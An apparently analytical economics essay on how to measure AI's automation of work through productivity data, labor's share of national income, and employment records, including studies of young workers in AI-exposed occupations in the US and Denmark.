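| σ = 0.3 (main estimate) | 3.6 points a year | 87 percent |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 points a year | 134 percent |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 0.1 points a year | no figure given |

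*US private business, 1950 to 2023. A loss above 100 percent means that TFP would have fallen.*

The last row matters most. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, machines' minimum lead over people falls to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti leave the corresponding loss blank, but multiplying that lead by capital's share of income gives only a few percent of TFP growth. The true loss could be much larger, because the method gives a minimum, but the data would no longer show that automation accounted for most growth.

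These tests show how much an error in ChatGPT's labels would matter, but not how large the error is. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times and add error bars. That would measure how consistent the labels are, but ChatGPT could give the same wrong label every time. A better check would be to have historians of each industry label a random sample of tasks, or to compare the labels with old surveys of factory and farm machinery.

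The minimum also relies on the assumption that firms tend to start by automating the tasks that use the most labor. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines. The frozen economy is also unrealistic because inventors would have worked on different things if they had known that machines could never take on new tasks.

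I find the general argument convincing, though the 87 percent figure is fragile. Machines have improved quickly, and the improvements have spread because firms found more uses for the machines. But the calculation used ChatGPT's labels, so its results can't confirm that those labels are right. We can use productivity data to work out what an automated share would mean for growth, but we need to get the share from another source first.

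### Costs that come before gains

Factories had electricity long before they became much more productive. As Aghion and Bunel explain, early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with similar machines lined up along a central rotating shaft. The gains came in the 1910s, when smaller motors let each machine run independently and owners could rearrange the factory floor. The process took about thirty years.

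Aghion and Bunel expect AI's gains to arrive in the next few years, counting thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s. Their estimate depends on the starting date. The San Francisco Fed (2026) notes that ChatGPT appeared nearly seventy years after AI research began. Counting from ChatGPT's release instead would give 2052.

While firms reorganize, official productivity can fall. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 employees usually produces $10 million of output a year. For one year, ten of them stop their normal work to clean up records and redesign procedures for use with AI. Output falls to $9 million with the same hours, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The next year, all 100 return to their usual work and, with AI's help, produce $11 million, so measured productivity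 rises by 22 percent.

Neither figure is right, because in the first year the employees also produced the new records and procedures, which the national accounts mostly don't count as investment. If that work was worth $1 million, output was $10 million in the first year and $11 million in the second, a rise of 10 percent. Official figures understate productivity growth while firms are building these uncounted assets and overstate it when the assets start to raise output.

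The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI just because productivity is flat. But people can also use it to excuse any disappointing result, since flat productivity is consistent with both hidden investment and AI that doesn't work. Data on what firms spend on training, data preparation and reorganization would help distinguish between the two.

Productivity growth could also fade after AI has spread. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised output per hour as people adopted it, but growth returned to normal once everyone had one. The dynamo led to further inventions in many industries, and the microscope helped scientists make discoveries, so their effects on growth lasted longer. If AI is more like the light bulb, productivity growth will eventually slow even though machines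 still do all the tasks they took over.

### AI in the national accounts

National accounts measure what people buy, so they miss much of what AI provides for free. If someone writes a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, GDP falls by $500, even though a machine has taken over most of the task and the customer is better off.

Quality improvements create a similar problem. A chatbot subscription may still cost $20 a month after the company replaces the model with a far better one. If statisticians treat the two as the same product, they record no increase in output. This choice greatly affects measured growth, as the gap between Korinek and McKelvey's growth rates for AI spending and AI output showed.

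GDP can capture AI's growth even when national accountants mismeasure the AI that businesses buy. When a business pays for AI by the month or by the request, accountants treat the payment as an intermediate input, like a bakery's flour, and subtract it from the business's output. If they underestimate how much AI a call center gets for its money, the AI company looks less productive than it is and the call center looks more productive, but the errors cancel in the national total. Quality adjustments change GDP only for AI that goes to consumers, foreign customers or long-term investment.

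The accounts can also make AI look more productive than it is. Building a data center adds to GDP, whether or not the AI inside ever takes over a task. Once open, the data center adds to the country's capital, which usually raises output per hour. TFP subtracts the contribution of the extra capital, so it is a better guide than labor productivity during an investment boom.

### More code than software

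In software development, a large increase in activity can produce a much smaller increase in output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise proportionately.

Bottlenecks could explain the whole gap between code and releases. Suppose writing code takes 36 percent of the time behind a release, and people spend the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the team needs 77 percent as much time per release and can produce 30 percent more of them. The 36 percent is an assumption chosen to fit the gap, not a finding of the study. Developers may also be writing longer programs, or splitting the same work into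 more pieces.

More software releases don't help much if nobody uses them, and people may not have time to try more software. A firm that sells software could make 30 percent more products and earn the same revenue. Much open-source software is free, so even popular releases may add little to GDP directly.

Releases, downloads and sales are the right measures of what AI has done for the economy, and the 180 percent figure would badly mislead anyone who used it for that purpose. The automated share depends on who writes the code. If AI now writes most of a program that people used to write, it has taken over that task even if the number of programs is the same as before. The modest rise in output is therefore poor evidence that little automation has taken place.

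### The 2026 rise in US productivity

US labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on December 8, shows that businesses outside farming produced more without an increase in hours worked. Productivity was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier.

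Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that the first estimate of productivity growth for the quarter, published a month earlier, was 3.6 percent. It was later revised up, mainly because statisticians had raised their estimate of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. The estimate of productivity growth over the year rose from 2.1 percent, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4 percent. That revision of 0.3 points is about four times the annual boost to TFP that Acemoglu expects from AI. An effect as small as Acemoglu's estimate would be impossible to see in a single year's data, while one as large as Anthropic's unadjusted 1.8 points should become visible within a few years.

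Economists disagree about how much of the recent growth AI has caused. Mutikani reports that economists and policymakers expect heavy spending on AI to raise productivity significantly, and that higher productivity could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month while GDP grew quickly. The president of the San Francisco Fed wrote in February 2026 that AI's effect on productivity growth was still uncertain. These two views are compatible because the first is mostly about future gains.

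The size of the recent increase in productivity growth depends on the period used for comparison. Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, and an average of 2.2 percent since 1947. The increase is therefore 0.8 points a year by the first comparison but only 0.1 points by the second. The 0.8-point increase matches Aghion and Bunel's estimate for a boom like the one computers brought, but it can't all be due to recent AI, because the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT's release and included a pandemic in between.

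Workers' own reports suggest that AI could have made a noticeable difference to productivity. Bick and colleagues estimated that it saved 1.4 percent of work hours in late 2024. If workers had turned all of that time into extra output, productivity would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Some of them surely took longer breaks or did work that didn't add to output. But the estimate leaves out tasks that AI had taken over completely, and both the technology and its use have advanced since then.

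Differences between industries don't show whether AI caused the increase either. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the national increase came from other industries, including the office-based services that use AI most. We would expect this if AI were responsible, but manufacturing productivity has barely grown since 2007, so most of the growth would probably have come from other industries even without AI.

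A better test would compare productivity growth in industries that use AI for many of their working hours with growth in those that use it for few, before and after 2022. It would need to allow for the pandemic and for industries that were already growing fast, such as software. This could show how much AI adds to output per hour. Researchers would still need to know which tasks people had stopped doing before they could estimate the share of the economy that AI has automated.

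## Labor's share of national income

When a machine takes over a task, the money that paid a worker goes to the machine's owner. The labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, therefore seems like a natural measure of automation. Statistical offices already publish it, and it should reflect tasks that people have stopped doing, which surveys of workers miss.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses a model in which a sector's labor share equals 1 minus its automated share, so the labor share measures automation exactly. This holds only if firms spend the same fraction of their budget on a task however cheap it becomes. If they spend a smaller fraction on tasks that become cheaper, the labor share can stay the same while machines take over more work.

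### Automation and better machines

In the simplest task model, all tasks are equally important, machines are equally productive at every task they do, and so are people. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derive how such an economy divides its income. With productivity included, their formula is

**capital income ÷ labor income = (β ÷ (1 − β))^(1/σ) × (effective capital ÷ effective labor)^((σ − 1)/σ)**

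β is the automated share, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Effective capital is the quantity of machines and software multiplied by their productivity. Effective labor is hours of work multiplied by people's productivity.

If σ is 0.5, the exponents are 2 and −1. When β rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the first term rises from 0.44 to 1, which multiplies the income ratio by 2.25. If effective capital also grows 2.25-fold relative to effective labor, the second term falls by the same factor, and the labor share stays the same even though machines now do half of all tasks instead of two-fifths.

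| Automated share (β) | Effective capital relative to labor (start = 1) | Capital income ÷ labor income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.43 | 70 percent |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 | 51 percent |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 70 percent |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.24 | 81 percent |

*A hypothetical economy with σ = 0.5 and a starting labor share of 70 percent.*

In the last row, the labor share rises despite the extra automation because machines have made the automated tasks so cheap that most spending goes to the tasks people still do.

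A 2.25-fold rise is not extreme. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. A 3-point lead would produce such a rise in about 27 years, even if firms bought no more machines.

The economists Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that automation, which raises capital's share of income, and better machines, which lower it, can balance for a long time. An economy can therefore grow steadily with stable shares even when automation is far from complete. They also used industry data to estimate what fraction of tasks machines do, which required assuming that automation and better machines were the only sources of productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti note that, on this assumption, machines in US manufacturing have barely become more productive at their tasks since 1960. Income data fit that result, but they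 also fit Jones and Tonetti's own estimate, which allows for other sources of growth and has machines' productivity growing at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's across the sectors they study.

The labor share can stay high even when machines do almost everything. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining human tasks each year. Capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off at about a third, while the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent. In a February 2026 talk, Jones and Tonetti described three possible futures. If machines take over every task, the labor share falls to zero. If people permanently keep some tasks, the labor share eventually rises to 100 percent. If human tasks dwindle but never disappear, the labor share stays at about two-thirds. A government that saw the labor share rising could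 not tell whether automation had stalled or had gone so far that the few remaining human tasks were very expensive.

Computers are the best real example of machines improving while their share of income falls. Their share of US private-business income has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent since the late 1990s. Jones and Tonetti point out that a σ below 1 predicts this. AI's share could fall too, though the recent boom in AI spending may push the computer share back up for a while.

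If σ were above 1, better machines would lower the labor share too, and the two forces would no longer offset each other. Most estimates are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite an analysis of many earlier studies, whose preferred estimate is 0.3, and two recent papers with values between 0.4 and 0.7. These studies measure how easily capital substitutes for labor overall, and their estimates are an upper limit on σ for tasks. But Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who attribute the falling labor share to the falling price of machines, estimated a value above 1 from differences between countries.

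### What counts as labor income

In the third quarter of 2026, labor's share of the output of US businesses outside farming was 52.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the same quarter, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The second figure covers the whole economy, including government, and leaves out the earnings of the self-employed.

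Self-employed people earn a mixture of pay for their work and profit on their business, and nobody records the two separately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the pay by assuming that they earn the same hourly rate as employees in the same sector. AI could distort this estimate. Suppose a freelance translator earns $60,000 for 1,500 hours of work, and employees in her sector average $40 an hour. All of her income counts as labor income. If AI lets her do the same work for the same income in 750 hours, only $30,000 counts as labor income. The other $30,000 counts as capital income, although she owns no more capital than before.

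A business's legal form also affects the labor share. A doctor who incorporates her practice and takes part of her earnings as profit lowers the labor share without changing her work. Changes in how businesses record income are one of the explanations economists debate, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

Housing affects measures of the labor share that cover the whole economy. National accounts treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves, and nearly all of that rent is capital income. Martinez (2019), in *Automation, Growth and Factor Shares*, summarizes work by Matthew Rognlie, who found that rising housing income largely accounts for the fall in the labor share. Rising housing income has nothing to do with automation, but it can't explain much of the fall in the Bureau's series, which excludes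 owner-occupied housing.

Depreciation is the value that capital loses through wear and aging. Suppose a firm adds $100 of value, pays its workers $60 and loses $10 to depreciation. Its labor share is 60 percent of gross income and 67 percent of net income, which subtracts depreciation. If the firm switches to AI chips that wear out or become obsolete faster, and depreciation rises to $20, the gross share is still 60 percent but the net share rises to 75 percent. Net income is the better guide to what owners can spend, but the headline US figures use gross income.

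Intangible assets such as software and research cause a related problem. Suppose a firm pays programmers $10 to write software for its own use. If accountants treat this as an everyday cost, value added might be $100 and total pay might be $60, for a labor share of 60 percent. If they treat the software as an investment, value added rises to $110 while pay stays at $60, so the labor share drops to 55 percent. One study that Martinez cites attributes most of the decline in the aggregate labor share to the growing depreciation of intangibles. AI models are intangible assets too, so an AI boom could lower the measured share through accounting alone.

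National accounts can record stock-based pay in the wrong year or not at all. US accounts generally count ordinary stock options as pay when employees exercise them, which may be years after the work. A founder's gains on her own shares don't count as labor income, even if they mostly reward her work. The recorded labor share of a young AI company may therefore depend as much on its stock price as on whether people or AI do its work.

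Companies can also move profits between countries on paper, which changes each country's measured labor share without automating any tasks. If a US company earns $100 of income, pays workers $60 and books $10 of profit in Ireland, the measured US labor share is 60 out of 90, or 67 percent. If a change in tax law leads the company to book that profit in the US instead, the share falls back to 60 percent. Ireland's labor share moves the opposite way.

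### Rival explanations of the decline

The size and timing of the US decline depend on the series. Restrepo describes a notable fall over the past forty years, particularly in manufacturing and retail. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November 2026 that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after World War II and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites a fall from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. The 1987 figure must come from a different series than the Bureau's quarterly nonfarm series, which peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026).

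The best evidence that automation lowers the labor share comes from individual firms. Most of the firm-level studies Restrepo reviews found that the labor share fell at firms that adopted automation technology. The task model predicts this fall for a single firm whatever the value of σ. The effect on the whole economy is harder to predict, because automation also changes wages and moves business from one firm to another.

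Martinez combined O\*NET's task data with census records and industry accounts for 1972 to 2010. His fitted model reproduces more than half of the fall in manufacturing's labor share. In the model, the labor share falls when the most automated firms automate further but rises when the least automated firms catch up. The effect of AI could therefore depend on whether it spreads mainly among technology companies or among small firms that still do most things by hand. The estimate covers only manufacturing, and its data end 12 years before ChatGPT was released.

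A second group of studies attributes the decline to market power. Simcha Barkai argues that the cost of capital has fallen as a share of income along with labor's share, leaving more pure profit. If machines were simply replacing people, we would expect firms to spend a larger share of income on machines. Other researchers found that sales have moved toward firms with low labor shares. Suppose one firm pays 70 percent of its income to workers and another pays 40 percent. If the second firm grows from a fifth of their combined income to half, the combined labor share falls from 64 to 55 percent, even though neither firm's labor share has changed.

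These explanations overlap. Restrepo reports that firms that automate tend to gain sales from their competitors, so automation may be one reason why firms with low labor shares have grown. Some firms also grew by buying their rivals, so neither automation nor market power is likely to explain the whole shift.

Globalization may have lowered labor's share because US companies moved labor-intensive work, such as call centers, abroad. Michael Elsby and colleagues found that the labor share fell most in US industries that faced the largest increases in imports. This explanation fits manufacturing well, but automation and imports affected many of the same industries, so their effects are hard to separate.

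Workers' weaker bargaining power could lower labor's share without any change in who does which task. Unions have declined, and Phillips writes that workers' position has worsened markedly in the last half-decade. AI could help lower the share in this way before it automates anything, if workers accept smaller raises because they fear that software could replace them.

Autor and Kausik also list demographic change among the leading explanations. Researchers do not yet agree on how much each cause contributed to the decline. Tracking individual firms would help, because automation should lower a firm's labor share after it automates tasks, while weaker bargaining power among workers should lower the share even at firms that automate nothing.

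### The 2026 record low

The latest US labor share, 52.7 percent, is the lowest since the Bureau's series began in 1947. In early 2000 it was 63.9 percent (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). On the broader measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of US income (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

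Most of the fall in labor's share came before generative AI. The chart Phillips published shows the nonfarm share mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so at least 7 of the 11 percentage points of decline had occurred by 2010.

The pattern of the recent fall doesn't point clearly to AI either. The labor share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than productivity and prices combined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that, in the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 4.5 percent, productivity 2.1 percent and the prices of business output 4.1 percent. Pay growth was therefore about 1.7 percentage points below the combined growth of productivity and prices, which lowered the labor share by about 0.9 percentage points.

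Much of that happened in the second quarter, when business prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0 percent while productivity grew at an ordinary 2.1 percent. Corporate profits rose 9 percent in the same quarter, Crosby reports. If AI had suddenly taken over a lot of work, we would expect productivity to jump, not prices. The third quarter fits the AI explanation better, since productivity grew quickly and prices rose more slowly, but it is only one quarter.

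Revisions are also large compared with the changes people want to detect. The first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1 percent, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered it to 53.7 percent in June. The Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gave the next quarter's figure. The price and cost data in the November release imply about 53.4 percent for that quarter, but Barr still used 52.8 percent in a speech a week later. Past declines in many countries have averaged only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, according to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*.

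Even if automation had caused the entire fall in labor's share of US income since 2000, from 63.9 to 52.7 percent, we could not tell from the fall alone how much automation there had been. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that machines did 40 percent of tasks in 2000. The simple formula then implies that β, the share of tasks done by machines, rose by 6 points if effective capital has grown only as fast as effective labor, by 14 points if it has doubled relative to labor, and by 23 points if it has quadrupled.

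The international evidence is older and mixed. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that labor's share of corporate income worldwide fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012. But Autor and Kausik found that labor's share of income across the whole economy rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021 in eleven rich countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Firms in these countries could buy much the same robots and software as American firms, so technology alone probably doesn't explain the American decline.

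A steady labor share in these eleven countries is consistent with a good deal of automation. Del Río and Rebelo, in *OECD labour share trends*, estimate that capital became less efficient and labor more efficient in the vast majority of 29 countries. As Aghion and colleagues explain, automation has this effect when σ is below 1, because it spreads capital over more tasks and concentrates people on fewer. The same pattern could have other causes, such as statisticians overestimating the growth of the capital stock.

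### Taxes, wages and ownership

Governments have good reason to watch the labor share because a fall can reduce tax revenue, whether the cause is AI, imports or market power. Most rich countries rely heavily on income and payroll taxes, and many tax capital more lightly than labor. If a government collects 30 percent of labor income and 20 percent of capital income, a 5-point fall in the labor share costs it 0.5 percent of national income every year.

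*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* tests the effects of much larger shocks on public finances. In one scenario, automation confined to the private sector lowers the European Union's labor share by about 8 percentage points if public services adjust to demand, and by almost 10 if they don't. At the pace of past declines, a fall of that size would take at least 40 years. These scenarios are not forecasts, but they show why a finance ministry might want to track the labor share alongside more direct measures of automation.

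Wages can rise while the labor share falls. The average hourly wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per hour, so if output per hour rises by 20 percent and the labor share falls from 60 to 55 percent, wages rise by 10 percent. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 0.7 percent after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, even as the labor share reached a record low.

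Autor and Kausik estimate that a 1 percent fall in the US labor share raises wages by 2.4 percent. This estimate depends on the units they use for capital. When σ is close to 1, their formula for the effect of a 1 percent rise in the share on wages is roughly 1 − λ × ln(k), where λ is the labor share and k is capital per hour worked. If λ is 0.6 and k is $200, the formula gives −2.2, so a lower share raises wages. If the same $200 is written as 0.2 thousand dollars, it gives +2.0, so a lower share reduces wages. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that more automation would help workers. Autor and Kausik note that their result assumes competitive markets, and that a fall caused by market power would lower wages directly.

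How a lower labor share affects inequality depends on who owns the capital. Autor and Kausik contrast resource-rich countries where a few people control the income with Norway, which puts its oil profits into a public fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. The labor share also does not measure inequality among workers, since a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wages both count as labor income. If AI moved pay from customer service representatives to the engineers who replaced them with software, the labor share might not change.

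## Employment records and job losses blamed on AI

Employment records can show changes that the labor share does not, such as a firm replacing customer service representatives with engineers. Payroll companies and tax authorities update these records every month, often with each worker's age, occupation and employer, but the records seldom show why a job disappeared. Economists try to infer the reason by comparing groups of workers, and some politicians want to ask employers directly.

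### Comparing more and less exposed workers

In the standard test, researchers rank occupations by exposure to AI, usually with the 2023 ratings. They then compare employment growth in the most and least exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If both groups had been growing by 2 percent a year, and then the most exposed occupations stopped growing while the least exposed kept the same pace, researchers would estimate that AI had reduced growth in the most exposed occupations by 2 percentage points a year.

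Comparing employment in occupations exposed to AI with employment in the least exposed ones measures AI's effect correctly only if both groups would have kept growing at the same rate without AI. This is a strong assumption, because exposed occupations are mostly office jobs and the least exposed are mostly manual, so a recession or a rise in interest rates may affect them differently. The exposure ratings also have to match where people actually use AI. If the ratings contain random errors, the comparison will tend to understate AI's effect.

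AI must also have no effect on the comparison group. Suppose each group has 1,000 workers and AI eliminates 50 jobs in the exposed group. If all 50 people find work in the comparison group, employment falls by 5 percent in the exposed group and rises by 5 percent in the comparison group. The gap is 10 percentage points, twice the exposed group's loss, even though nobody is out of work. If AI instead eliminates 50 jobs in each group, the gap is zero.

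### Young workers in US payroll records

The most widely discussed results come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026.

Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent after November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of mass job loss. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

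The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's labels to separate automation from augmentation. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where Claude was used mostly for automation, but not in those with the most augmentation. This is their best evidence that AI contributed to the fall, since a general slump in office work wouldn't obviously follow that pattern. But as with the automation share, the labels can't show whether Claude took over anyone's task.

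The 19 percent figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where a change in the survey's weights may be part of the reason.

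Government records that cover more employers do show a decline. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, who found a 12.4 percent fall for workers aged 22 to 24. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses the Current Population Survey, puts the decline relative to other workers at about an eighth, although the number of young people in exposed jobs barely changed in that survey.

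### Rival explanations for the gap

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so higher rates may explain some of the job losses blamed on AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure. Their estimate barely changes when they account for this sensitivity. But their measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software companies. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline in the Census data to monetary policy.

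Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A tax change that took effect in 2022 made the cuts worse, because firms could no longer deduct the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it. If either were the main cause of the gap, excluding the technology sector should shrink it a lot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap hardly changes when they exclude computer occupations and is only slightly smaller when they exclude technology firms. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025, and the gap has widened since.

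Outsourcing and remote work are harder to rule out as causes. A job that can be done from home in Ohio may also be doable from Manila, and managers may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that can't be done from home, including bank teller and file clerk, so remote work can't be the whole explanation. But Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring was much weaker after adjusting for remote work.

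Education makes the most difference to the estimate.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap for workers aged 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

*Employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The 8-point gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero.*

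The fall from 18 to 9 could mean two things. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared for work, in which case the smaller number is closer to AI's effect. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. The gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, so education probably does not explain all of it.

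The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because exposed jobs did unusually well in 2020, when office staff could work from home. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed and has since fallen by about 30, but the first 13 points of that fall only reversed the rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that a return to normal should have ended in late 2022, when the gap was back at its earlier level, but the decline continued for more than three years after that.

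That is a good reply to the idea that the pandemic boom simply wore off, but a weaker one to the idea that young office workers always suffer when hiring is slow. Meng and Chen note that similar relative declines happened around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened, but the Youth Unemployment Crisis Is Already Here* (2026) describes a slowdown in summer hiring of teenagers even in the sectors that AI affects least. People starting their careers depend on new openings, so a hiring slump hurts them more than it hurts people who already have jobs.

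Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive facts, not as estimates of what AI caused. The gap has kept growing for so long, and follows automated use so closely, that AI probably accounts for some of it, but the data don't show how much.

### How much the null results rule out

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, ran the test with observed exposure, Anthropic's usage-based measure. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations. They did find that hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 into those occupations had fallen by about 14 percent relative to unexposed ones, a result that was barely statistically significant. Some of those young people may have stayed in their old jobs or chosen other careers, and surveys often record job changes wrongly. (TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected a chart of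 these hiring rates three days after publication, because its labels had swapped the two groups.)

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, has repeatedly checked whether the mix of US jobs is changing. In its first report, from October 2025, the lab found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed, its researchers write in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. Exposure hadn't risen among the unemployed either. The lab's October 14, 2026 analysis again found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

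If AI is closing off entry-level work, new graduates should be among the first affected. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in their unemployment in June, July and August 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result was the same when the measure included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

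Meng and Chen asked how large AI's effect on employment could be without showing up in these comparisons. Workers report that AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours, or about 0.36 hours for each hour they use it. If employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, employment would have fallen by about 0.36 percent for each percent of working time spent with AI. Meng and Chen repeated the Yale comparison with survey data and found that the fall could be as large as 0.39 percent, so the data can't rule out even this extreme case.

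If employers had converted all the saved time into job cuts, a country with about 150 million workers aged 18 to 64 would have 2 to 3 million fewer jobs. This calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to exposure, and nothing suggests that employers cut that many jobs. But a survey of this size could find "no clear effect" even if there were a loss that most people would call large.

### Firms that adopt AI in Denmark

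Exposure ratings don't show which employers use AI. Danish researchers can get around this by linking surveys on AI to government records of every employee's job and pay.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, in eleven occupations highly exposed to AI, including customer support, accounting and software development. It compared chatbot users with similar workers who didn't use them, through December 2024, and found no effect on earnings or hours. The estimates rule out an average change of more than 2 percent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations declined in Denmark, as in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

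That last finding is a serious reason to doubt that AI caused the decline, but it isn't conclusive. About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots even where their employer did nothing to encourage it. An employer might also stop hiring juniors before it introduces any AI, because it expects AI to do their work soon.

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), three economists at Denmark's central bank, reached a different result. In *Prompting Change*, a set of slides from June, they compared firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never did. After two years, the adopters' employment was about 8 percent below its earlier trend. The shortfall was largest among workers under 30 and came from reduced hiring. When the firms were weighted differently, the shortfall was about 14 percent.

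A firm can fall below trend while still growing. One that grew by 5 percent a year before 2023 and by 1 percent a year afterward would be more than 7 percent below trend after two years, with more staff than it started with. Adopters tend to be larger and more productive, so they may have just had an unusually good period. The two studies also define adoption differently. The central bank economists count firms that use any kind of AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard look at chatbots in eleven occupations.

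Bonin and colleagues found no visible effect on total employment in Denmark, apparently because other firms hired the workers that AI-adopting firms did not. Norwegian records also show little overall change. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) found that private-sector employment grew by 0.1 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and 0.3 percent in the least exposed between October 2022 and February 2026.

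### Asking employers for the reason

Asking employers seems like an easy way to find out which job losses AI caused, since they know more than economists do about why they cut jobs, and many already volunteer a reason. US technology firms announced 81,747 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 and cited AI for nearly half of them, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*. Even if all of those attributions are right, the layoffs blamed on AI, about 40,000, were less than 1 percent of the US total for a quarter, since employers typically lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month.

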